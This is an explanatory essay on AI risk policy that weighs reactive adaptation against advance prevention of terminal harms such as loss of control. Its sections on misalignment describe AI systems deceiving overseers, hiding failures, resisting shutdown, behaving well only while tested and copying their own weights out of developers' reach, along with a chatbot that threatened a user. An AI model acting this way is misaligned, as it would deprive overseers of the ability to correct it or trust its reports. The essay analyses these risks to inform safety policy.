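# Adapting to Harm or Preventing It: Irreversible Risks and Misaligned AI

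## Adapting to harm, preventing it, and what "irreversible" means

Societies usually deal with a danger after it has done some damage. In the United Kingdom, the number of pedestrians hit by cars rose and later fell, as did the number of smokers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats both as ordinary cases of a society adjusting to a new risk, with speed limits, safety campaigns and warier pedestrians all helping to reduce road deaths. The correction was often slow. People kept smoking for decades after the evidence of harm was clear, and a great many died. Correction eventually worked because there were still people to count the deaths, argue about the cause and change the rules.

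Some researchers doubt that society can rely on correcting its mistakes after the damage when it comes to advanced artificial intelligence. A sufficiently capable system that acted against its developers' wishes might deprive them of the means to stop it, and so of any chance to correct the mistake. The worry predates advanced AI. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, observed that most decisions are reactions to what has already happened, and that a society in fear of catastrophe would instead have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

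### Adapting, preventing, and the capacity in between

Reactive adaptation means changing behaviour, rules or defences in response to a harm that has already appeared. The vocabulary comes largely from climate policy, where "adaptation" on its own has a wider sense. The *Annex II Glossary* (2022) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines it as adjustment to "actual or expected climate and its effects". That covers both a farmer who changes crops after several dry summers and a city that raises its sea wall because of a forecast. An earlier IPCC *Glossary of Terms* (2001) distinguished the two, defining anticipatory adaptation as adaptation that takes place before anyone observes the impacts of climate change. The climate research group Zero Carbon Analytics uses a matching definition of reactive adaptation, as adaptation that takes place afterwards.

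Anticipatory prevention means acting to stop a harm before it occurs. In climate policy this is called mitigation, which means cutting emissions to reduce warming. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, argues that if a technology is likely to do serious harm before anyone can develop a remedy, its designers must reduce the risk in the design. The drawback is that acting early means relying on a forecast. In the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but ask for a stronger justification because it restricts what people may do on account of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.

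The city with its new sea wall fits neither description well. It acted early, but the wall does not stop the sea from rising. The wall gives the city resilience, which is the capacity, mostly built beforehand, to absorb a harm, limit it and recover. A hospital's backup generator is another example. The hospital buys, installs and tests it while the grid is working, then depends on it when the grid fails. People build resilience before the harm and use it after, so it lies between the two strategies and advocates of both tend to claim it.

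Scholars differ on whether resilience operates before or after harm. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, report that disaster researchers look for it after the shock, in how quickly a city rebuilds, whereas researchers who study organisations look for it before, in the ability to notice a coming disturbance and adjust to it. They describe a spectrum from preventing something bad, through keeping it from getting worse, to recovering from it, and choose a definition that covers most of that spectrum. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens grouped resilience with liability, as an approach that operates after harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor adopted that scheme in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but they argued that resilience combines approaches that act before and after harm, since it consists of steps people take beforehand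 to limit the damage when harm comes.

Resilience can be defined so broadly that it includes prevention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides resilience into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting to the next one. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that AI-assisted attackers cannot easily obtain a pathogen, and protocols for responding to cyberattacks. Most people would call the screening prevention, because it stops the attack from happening. If resilience covers everything from screening orders to rebuilding hospitals, there is no other strategy to compare it with, so the narrower sense of absorbing, limiting and recovering from harm is more useful here.

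The word "adaptation" causes a similar difficulty in writing about AI. Bernardi and colleagues use it for any change a society can make without altering which AI capabilities exist or who has them. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into handing over secrets. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which makes the attack less likely. It can train staff to recognise such emails, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files learns less from them. These measures work only if they are in place before the theft. A call for "societal adaptation to AI" therefore probably means preparing in advance, in large part by building resilience in the sense above, rather than waiting to see what happens.

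### Three grades of harm

In the literal sense, every harm is irreversible. Boin and colleagues remark that a stricken city never returns to its earlier state, and that what people call a return to the status quo is really a new status quo. For policy, "irreversible" has to mean, more narrowly, that nobody can undo the harm at any acceptable cost or within any relevant time. Even this definition covers very different kinds of loss, and much of the disagreement about AI depends on those differences.

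Some harms are expensive but possible to undo. A flooded town is the usual example. Chicago recovered quickly from its Great Fire and San Francisco from its earthquake, but Boin and colleagues judged that New Orleans had still not recovered in 2010 from the damage Hurricane Katrina did in 2005. They add that whether a city has recovered depends on the standard, since one that functions again may count as recovered even if it looks different. Either way, money and time can restore most of what the town did for its inhabitants.

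Other harms are permanent but survivable. No sum of money can revive an extinct species or the people killed by an epidemic. The people who drowned in the flooded town are also a permanent loss, since most disasters mix the grades of harm. A decision can be permanent too. When a developer publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them. Hosting sites can take the model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that no one can recall the copies already stored elsewhere. Society can still repair the software that the model helps criminals to attack, prosecute the criminals, and think harder before the next release.

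A terminal harm is an irreversible harm that also destroys the ability of those affected to correct later mistakes. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a harm could also be terminal without killing anyone, if it left people living indefinitely under arrangements they had no power to change.

Only terminal harm makes learning from error impossible. Bernardi and colleagues describe this learning as a cycle in which a society identifies and assesses a risk and the possible responses to it, carries out the best response, and measures the result. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. A recoverable harm leaves the cycle intact and often speeds it up. A permanent harm can do the same, though with greater losses, because the survivors of an epidemic can build better laboratories than they had before. A terminal harm removes the people who run the cycle, or their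 power to act on what they find. A long history of recoveries is also weaker evidence of future recovery than it seems, because only societies that recovered are left to record it.

Whether a harm is terminal or only permanent depends on whom one is talking about. A flood that kills a family is terminal for the family but permanent for the town, which can raise its levee the next spring. The IPCC similarly defines adaptation limits for a particular actor, as the points at which that actor can no longer protect its objectives from intolerable risk by adapting. A limit is soft if options may exist but are not currently available, and hard if there are none. An island community might reach a hard limit while the rest of the world kept adapting and even learned from what happened to the island. Societies have always learned partly from harms that were terminal for somebody. Adapting fails for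 a society as a whole only when the harm is terminal for everyone who could have learned from it.

Delay can make a harm harder to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some AI risks may be path-dependent, meaning that damage becomes permanent if left unchecked even briefly. Their example is a sudden disruption of the labour market, which could lead to hardship and then to political instability that would be much harder to repair than the initial job losses. A society with a sound method of correcting harms can still act too slowly to prevent lasting damage from some of them.

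### Misaligned AI and loss of control

The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce software, analyse data and, as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train these systems on very large amounts of data and then on feedback about their answers, rather than writing rules for their behaviour, and cannot fully predict what the systems will do afterwards. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Bengio and colleagues extend the term to conflicts with the intentions of particular communities or society as a whole.

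Misalignment can arise without malice in at least two ways. Developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A system may also draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Commercial products have misbehaved too. An early version of a leading chatbot occasionally threatened users, telling one, "I can ruin you". Nobody intended this, and it did little damage.

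Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system has come to act beyond the control of any person or institution, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Misalignment is a property of an AI system, and it might help bring about this situation. Loss of control would also require that the AI have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot with bad goals has little opportunity, but a system with broad access to cloud computing could start new machines or copy its own weights out of its developer's reach.

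An AI could also evade control without being misaligned, because someone instructed it to, out of malice or a belief that people should have less power over such systems. People could even lose control without any AI resisting. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies handing over more and more decisions because the AI seems more efficient, until no human can oversee them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and distinguish it from active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight.

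Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find the usual definitions too narrow and complain that discussions of losing control seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, through disruption, even if no AI takes control of anything. Control also comes in levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. They accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time and does not require a very advanced AI. The definition suits an analysis of how control fails, but it covers both mild and catastrophic cases, so one still has to ask how severe the harm would be in any given case.

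The definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves that open as well, because it covers both cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is "impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes this the first division in a classification of such incidents. Where regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system and recover, and the harm resembles a vast disaster in which the deaths are permanent losses. Where regaining control is impossible, humanity could go extinct or be locked indefinitely into a diminished future, and that future would be a terminal harm if people could no longer change its course. One can also imagine a permanent but survivable case in between, in which a rogue program persists on scattered computers as a nuisance while people keep control of everything that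 matters.

People who place loss of control among the terminal harms do so mainly because a capable misaligned system might prevent people from correcting it. To go on pursuing its goal, it might give false information, conceal its actions or resist shutdown. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will identify dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the main dangers to come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends, and call these dangers extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Still others think people could lose control and, with great difficulty, regain it. Hardly anyone disputes that a terminal harm would be uniquely bad. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement over loss of control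 to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

These expectations lead to three positions. The first is that societies should keep adapting as AI harms appear, using resilience to limit the damage. The second is that they must prevent this harm in advance. The third is that they should prepare responses early and start them at warning levels, which are measured capabilities or events they have fixed beforehand. People who hold these positions disagree on five questions. What does decision theory recommend when a harm is irreversible? How well have adaptation and preparation worked against climate change and pandemics? How often have people stopped a danger before it did serious damage? Do small AI failures come before serious ones and lead to correction? Could people regain control of AI after losing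 it?

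## The case for adapting as harms appear

People who want societies to keep adapting to AI harms usually accept that AI can cause harm, but they think nobody can pick the real dangers out of a long list of imaginable ones. They argue that a society which tries to block them all will end up poorer, more ignorant and less safe. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known general version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), long before anyone applied it to AI. Boin and colleagues credit Wildavsky with helping to bring resilience into the social sciences, as a counterweight to an obsession with preventing risk. They add that the book won much praise but inspired little empirical work, so its claims still rest mostly on well-chosen examples.

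### Trial and error

The core of the argument dates from April 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. The accident seemed to refute an article Wildavsky had recently published, which contended that refusing all risk is the riskiest course. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that critics wanted to replace trial and error with a rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against harm. Since nobody knows beforehand how a new thing will turn out, the rule would forbid everything new, and would have forbidden the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and people learn to build better ones by running them and seeing what breaks. Banning risky trials therefore also prevents people from learning how to make later trials safer.

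Wildavsky did not think better forecasting would solve the problems with prevention, because the evils that might happen are endless compared with those that do. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* lists what a government has to know before it can prevent a harm: what the harm will be, how likely it is, and which remedy works without making matters worse. Governments seldom know all this about industrial chemicals. To estimate the cancer risk to people, regulators extrapolate from rodents given doses thousands of times larger, in proportion, than almost anyone encounters in ordinary life. Many statistical models fit the rodent data, but their estimates of the human risk differ by factors of thousands, and nobody can choose between them scientifically without knowing how the chemical causes cancer.

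The search for hidden dangers can also continue without end. Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, compared the risk assessment of the 1970s with the witch hunts of early modern Europe. An inquisitor had no rule for when to stop. He expected a witch to deny the charge, so he kept questioning the accused until they confessed. Similarly, a chemical that passes a test at parts per billion can always be tested again at parts per trillion. When the inquisitor Alonso Salazar y Frías reviewed the cases in Navarre, he found no instance of actual witchcraft, and after he banned torture and demanded independent evidence, the number of trials in Spain dropped steeply. Clark called the study an amateur's first attempt, and the comparison is loaded, since witches did not exist and some chemicals do cause cancer. Still, it supports the fair demand that people who warn of a danger name the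 observation that would change their minds.

Wildavsky argued that if nobody can foresee the particular danger, a society should build up wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and competent organisations, which help against any danger. He compared the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed tens of thousands by his figures, reproduced in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book *Searching for Safety*. Reviewers accepted his argument only in part. Katzman (1988), in a review of the book, agreed that wealth has made people safer on average but doubted that a little more of it always does, since people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, added that some of the gain in health probably came from governments that monitored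 public health, a form of anticipation, more actively than Wildavsky's preferences would allow.

Wildavsky also held that the whole stays stable only if its parts take risks, which he called the rule of sacrifice. Firms try things and some go bankrupt, which shows what works. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, describes very large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown, so that dangers appear before society commits to a response. Short noted that many separate trials protect the whole only while the failure of one part is independent of the failure of its backups. Trials by a thousand companies that all run on one AI model are not independent.

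### When Wildavsky preferred prevention

By Short's account, Wildavsky's book favours anticipation when people can predict a change well and also know well what to do about it. A town beside a river that floods every spring, with engineers who know how to build a levee, meets both conditions. If only one holds, Wildavsky still wanted more resilience and less anticipation, because a preventive measure based on half the necessary knowledge may do more harm than good and uses up money that could have bought safety elsewhere.

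That rule depends on whether prevention can work. Wildavsky's earlier 1979 letter gave a different rule, based on how much is at stake, under which a sensible society guards against only the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and deals with the rest as they occur. For energy, Wildavsky recommended a variety of sources, and would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. The letter adds that the more people trust future generations to choose wisely, the less they need to settle in advance. Wildavsky and Weiner made an exception for difficulties beyond recovery, but worried that a society could exhaust itself guarding against nightmares that never come, because the ones that might occur are potentially limitless.

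The two rules conflict on misaligned AI. Nobody can predict with much confidence how a loss of control would unfold, and nobody has a proven remedy, so the rule in the book favors resilience. But a terminal harm is the most dangerous kind, and it would leave no future generation able to choose, so the rule in the letter favors prevention. Katzman thought that anticipation is worthwhile for familiar technologies whose consequences are not catastrophic but difficult, if not impossible, for unfamiliar ones, which would make prevention hardest in the cases where people most want it.

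Short argued against Wildavsky in 1990 that centuries of industrial damage to the environment might be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, and that a policy of learning from errors fails when an error can't be reversed. A follower of Wildavsky can reply that anyone can imagine a fatal threshold for almost any technology, and that a society which stopped at each of them would never have had steam or vaccines. This is a good reply to a long list of conjectures but a poor one to a specific danger supported by specific evidence, so a defender of adaptation has to argue about AI itself.

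### Four ways to govern a new technology

Some defenders apply Wildavsky's argument to AI with little change. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that year. It argues that a government committee cannot choose the right safety measures, because people discover them only by developing and using AI. It therefore treats open-source AI as a cornerstone of safety, because it lets many parts of society face risks and adapt. On existential risk from AI, the post relies on the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that this is a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. The remark settles little, because distant possibilities can differ enormously in probability.

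Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use Marchant and Stevens's list of four approaches to a new technology. Risk analysis means estimating how likely and how bad a harm is, and acting if the estimate justifies it. Precaution means holding the technology back while serious doubts about its safety remain. Liability means making whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. Resilience means aiming for what Marchant and Stevens call a "soft landing" after a shock.

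Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution are poorly suited to AI, because people cannot establish an AI system's risks before deploying it. Liability is a better fit, but courts would struggle to trace a harm to its cause, and the fear of lawsuits might discourage useful development. That leaves resilience, which has the further advantage that many of its tools keep working when technology changes faster than the law.

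They object to risk analysis because they see no sound way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A car insurer can estimate the chance of an accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. For AI catastrophe there is neither a relevant set of past cases nor an exact model, so the published probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Multiplying such a number by an enormous loss gives a falsely precise result. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be false, and to treat better evidence about AI as a policy goal in itself.

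### Misalignment in a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI capabilities to keep increasing. They dispute that greater capability must lead to catastrophe. People would lose control only if greater capability gave AI systems more power and those systems then used it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be relied on so heavily, and would concentrate on keeping power from AI systems.

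Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from the way organisations adopt technology. The usual illustration of misalignment is the "paperclip maximiser", an AI that takes the goal of making paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor question how such a system would ever get the power to do this. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole them, its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. A system has to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a crude misreading of instructions would come to light early, before it did much harm.

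They support this with the history of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads had to stay small enough to be safe. The companies with poor safety records also did worse. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is a more awkward example for them, because companies neglected the harms of their recommendation algorithms without suffering much for it, largely because nobody could show which harms the algorithms had caused. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. In their own example of slow, careful adoption in medicine, early trials failed to reveal the fault in a tool for predicting sepsis, which performed well in its maker's internal tests and then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

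A deceptive system is harder for this argument than a literal-minded one, because it might behave well in every minor task while it is being observed and misbehave only after people have given it real power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that developers had already seen some deception in leading models by 2025. They regard it as an engineering problem, because testers can examine the inside of a model, which the model cannot easily prevent, and because advances in AI improve the detection of deception as well as the deception. They may be right, but good conduct in low-stakes work, which is strong evidence about a merely clumsy system, is weak evidence about one that can tell a test from real use. Safety then depends on how good the detectors are.

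The next layer of protection lies outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this point for deliberate misuse. A criminal can ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or let the criminal through. Email filters, browser warnings, access controls and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message, so they would also hinder a misaligned AI. Organisations can also give each system only the access its task requires, and fit it with circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Financial regulators strengthened such breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The market survived the harm and regulators then adapted, as advocates of reactive adaptation expect.

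Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research can help establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and the 2 per cent reflected the astronomers' ignorance of which, until more measurements settled the matter. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war within a decade is different because it depends on events that nobody can observe yet. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should fund research into misalignment before they impose drastic restrictions.

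The asteroid example supports research better than it supports waiting. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, and their observations could not alter the asteroid's path. Some of the evidence about advanced AI, by contrast, will come only from building and deploying more advanced AI, which may bring the danger nearer. Waiting for information has value, which economists call option value, but only if the choice is still open when the information arrives. A risk can also be speculative in this sense and still be large. Anyone who had to act before the measurements came in would still have faced a 2 per cent chance of an impact.

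Narayanan and Kapoor, like Wildavsky, argue that restriction has its own dangers. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build it or bans on releasing model weights. They argue that because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, enforcement would have to grow harsher over time. If it succeeded, many products would depend on a few models, and a flaw in one model would expose all the products built on it, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping models secret would have weak defences if someone stole one. Only researchers inside a handful of companies could study the most capable systems closely. Wildavsky made nearly the same argument in his 1979 letter. He wrote that the cost of guarding against every risk drives out small organisations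 and leaves large ones in control, and that when something unexpected happens, a uniform response is likely to be wrong everywhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claims in two ways that matter for terminal harm. They exclude military AI from their analysis, and they aim to describe the median of the outcomes they consider plausible. People who favor prevention worry mostly about the worst of those outcomes, so a correct description of the median can still leave their concern unaddressed.

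### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues had set out a practical scheme for adaptation in 2024, with less confidence that AI would turn out to be normal. They describe a chain of events in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two links, while adaptation acts on the rest. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence makes that use less likely to cause harm, and remedy limits the damage if harm occurs. If someone floods an election with fabricated videos, for example, a law against election interference is avoidance, and tools that trace a video's origin are defence. In an extreme case, the remedy is to hold the election again, as authorities in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done after disputed votes.

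They work on the later links because the earlier ones are weakening. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Some developers leave out safeguards, and small teams can cheaply strip them from a model whose weights they hold. Limits on what a model knows about viruses hamper medical students as well as terrorists. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a later post by one of the team, cites cars as a precedent. Although the number of vehicles kept rising, road deaths began to fall around 1970, partly because of seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and safety campaigns.

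Adaptation depends on society continuing to assess risks, respond and measure the results, and each step is harder for AI than it was for cars or tobacco. AI often contributes to harm indirectly, so incident reports may miss its role. Bernardi and colleagues therefore also want information from earlier stages, including large training runs, tests before release and figures on use. Knowing about a harm does not ensure action, as the slow response to smoking showed, and they fear that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond.

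Their hardest example is the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which can happen without anyone intending it. As AI systems take over from board members, policymakers and military commanders, the systems' work becomes too complicated for people to check, so people rely on other AI systems to audit it. The initial harm has occurred once AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. The eventual effects include bad decisions and a loss of human skill, and existential catastrophe if the systems' goals are incompatible with human ones.

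Bernardi and colleagues suggest responses at each point. For avoidance, regulators could forbid automating certain roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, just as they require trials of new medicines. For defence, the law could require human involvement in the most serious decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for nuclear launches, and could protect whistleblowers. For remedy, government agencies could "bust" harmful AI decision-makers, removing them from power much as antitrust authorities break up harmful corporate arrangements.

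People must adopt the first two groups of measures before they lose control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also doubt one of these measures, requiring a human to approve every AI decision, because they expect that person to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to a less careful competitor. Only the remedy comes after the harm, and it requires an agency that still has power over the system it wants to remove. That is plausible for an AI running one company, but much less so once AI systems make the high-stakes decisions throughout the economy, the government and the army. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI capabilities, and they offer their examples to prompt ideas without endorsing each measure.

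### When adaptation could make control harder

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, meaning they would help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press and labour markets, building technical expertise in government, requiring companies to report serious incidents, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth group consists of promoting competition, including through the open release of models, making AI widely available for defence, and spreading authority among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also doubt that compromise can resolve the conflict, because defending against a superintelligence calls for central control, while defending against people who abuse AI calls for spreading power out.

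They answer that governments should "cautiously pursue" the fourth group for now and become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently. This is sufficient for some of these policies. A government that has divided authority among several regulators can later put one in charge, and a government that has encouraged competition can later require competitors to hold licenses. Either change would cause considerable disruption, but the original policy does not prevent it.

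A government cannot undo an open release and can forbid only the next one. Being ready to change course is therefore enough only if the warning comes before somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model. The early warning systems on the no-regret list would have to detect the danger in time, and a government would have to act quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor do not specify which observation should trigger the change, although they want people to watch measures such as how fast organisations adopt AI for consequential tasks. Their choice of what to pursue "for now" also implies that they think the superintelligent case is unlikely, even though they distrust numerical estimates of its likelihood.

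Advocates of adapting can partly defend open release, because restriction may not keep the choice open either. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its Llama model only to researchers who asked for them, and within a week someone had leaked them online. A government that restricts open release might still face copies it cannot recall, and its society would be less prepared for them.

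## The case for preventing the harm in advance

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe in advance argue that the worst failures would take away governments' power to change course, so nobody could correct them afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy Earth's intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

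People learned to manage poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics by living through them many times. Nobody has lived through an existential disaster, and nobody could learn from one. Bostrom therefore called the reactive approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", unworkable for such risks. He argued that preventing them requires the foresight to anticipate new threats and a willingness to bear the moral and economic costs of prevention.

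The philosopher Toby Ord reached the same view in *The Precipice* (2020), writing that existential risks "require foresight rather than trial and error" because they "allow no second chances". In March 2020 he told Axios, for *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), that he did not think Covid-19 could plausibly end humanity, but that humanity had fumbled its response. He said trial and error only really works "when we can still feel the sting".

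### The argument in four steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, made the argument specifically about AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Together with Bostrom's and Ord's version, it runs:

1. People can learn from an error only if some of them survive it with the power to act on the lesson.
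2. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI would take that power away, by killing people or by permanently disempowering them.
3. So the first failure of that kind would also be the last, and nobody could use what it taught.
4. So people must get the safety of such a system right before it exists.

The first two steps are premises, and the third follows from them. The fourth also requires that someone will eventually build the system, since otherwise nobody has to make it safe. It also matters how likely the failure has to be before prevention is justified. Bostrom holds that, for the purpose of deciding what to do, a risk exists whenever people cannot rule the disaster out. Before the first atomic test, some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That later proved physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people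 had to decide with the knowledge they had. Given similar ignorance about misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor would fund research before restricting anything, whereas Bostrom would accept burdensome precautions while the question is open.

### What happens only once

The third step concerns mistakes made once AI systems could kill everyone if they tried, and does not imply that the first mistake with any AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI at that point, in a passage reproduced in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion of their book. Before it, people can watch an AI fail and try again, but afterwards a serious enough failure leaves nobody to try again. The transition happens only once, and whatever made earlier systems safe has to keep working after it.

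Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) defends the claim with cases from engineering and war. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair faults after it reached Mars. In 1982 an update meant to help its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive nothing more, so the engineers had no way to correct the error. In 1940 France learned things as German battalions came through the Ardennes forest one after another, but too late to extend the Maginot Line, the chain of forts along its border. France could survive individual soldiers' mistakes, but it had only one attempt at defending itself.

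Yudkowsky uses the French case to reject the replies that some mistakes are survivable, that progress will be continuous, and that people have experience with weaker systems, since all three were true of France. He accepts that experience helps, and says that the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost in 1993 just before it was due to enter orbit, would have failed much sooner without it.

He has two main reasons to doubt that safety methods will carry over. The first is that a system's situation changes as it becomes more powerful. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot overpower anyone, so its good behaviour may only reflect a lack of opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. The test would not give Bob a real dictator's power, because the townspeople could still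 beat him up.

The second problem is that the system changes. Training may alter a model's inner workings a great deal as it becomes more capable, and a model that designs its own successor may produce something quite different. Researchers could try to avoid both problems by making a weak model believe that it has a real chance to seize power, then watching what it does. But to know that this imitation matched the real thing, they would need a reliable theory of how the model thinks, which nobody has.

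These cases show that experience can mislead capable people, but not how often it does. Other NASA probes worked the first time. One participant in the discussion of the book observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, though nobody tested it there. These comparisons can't settle whether AI is more like the machine or the failed probe, because that depends on facts about AI.

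### Three ways correction can fail

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, reasons that if this method can deal with misalignment, humanity will probably survive, so AI safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it breaks down. This argument does not establish how likely those cases are. The method can break down because a failure is too large to survive, because people do not notice it, or because it develops too gradually to prompt a response.

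The four steps concern a failure too large to survive. Wentworth's example is a sudden jump in capability, where the first system to make the jump must have the right design from the start. People might see exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to do anything about it.

An AI system may hide its failures deliberately by behaving well until it has real power, but Wentworth argues that failures can also stay hidden without deliberate deception. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon write programs that fail silently, so the dashboard improves while the customers' problems remain. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has the same effect. It removes the faults that raters notice and favours those they overlook, even in models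 far too simple to plan a deception.

Wentworth argues that humanity survived past concealment of problems by large organisations because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. The argument therefore depends on how much more dangerous AI will be than that technology.

People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works as promised, and nobody thinks to ask whether it can be turned into a bomb. Asking a second AI what to worry about might not help, because people would have to judge its answer. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder could not easily tell which of two advisers was right about a strange black powder. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and once led alignment research at OpenAI, disagrees. He writes in *Where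 I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field.

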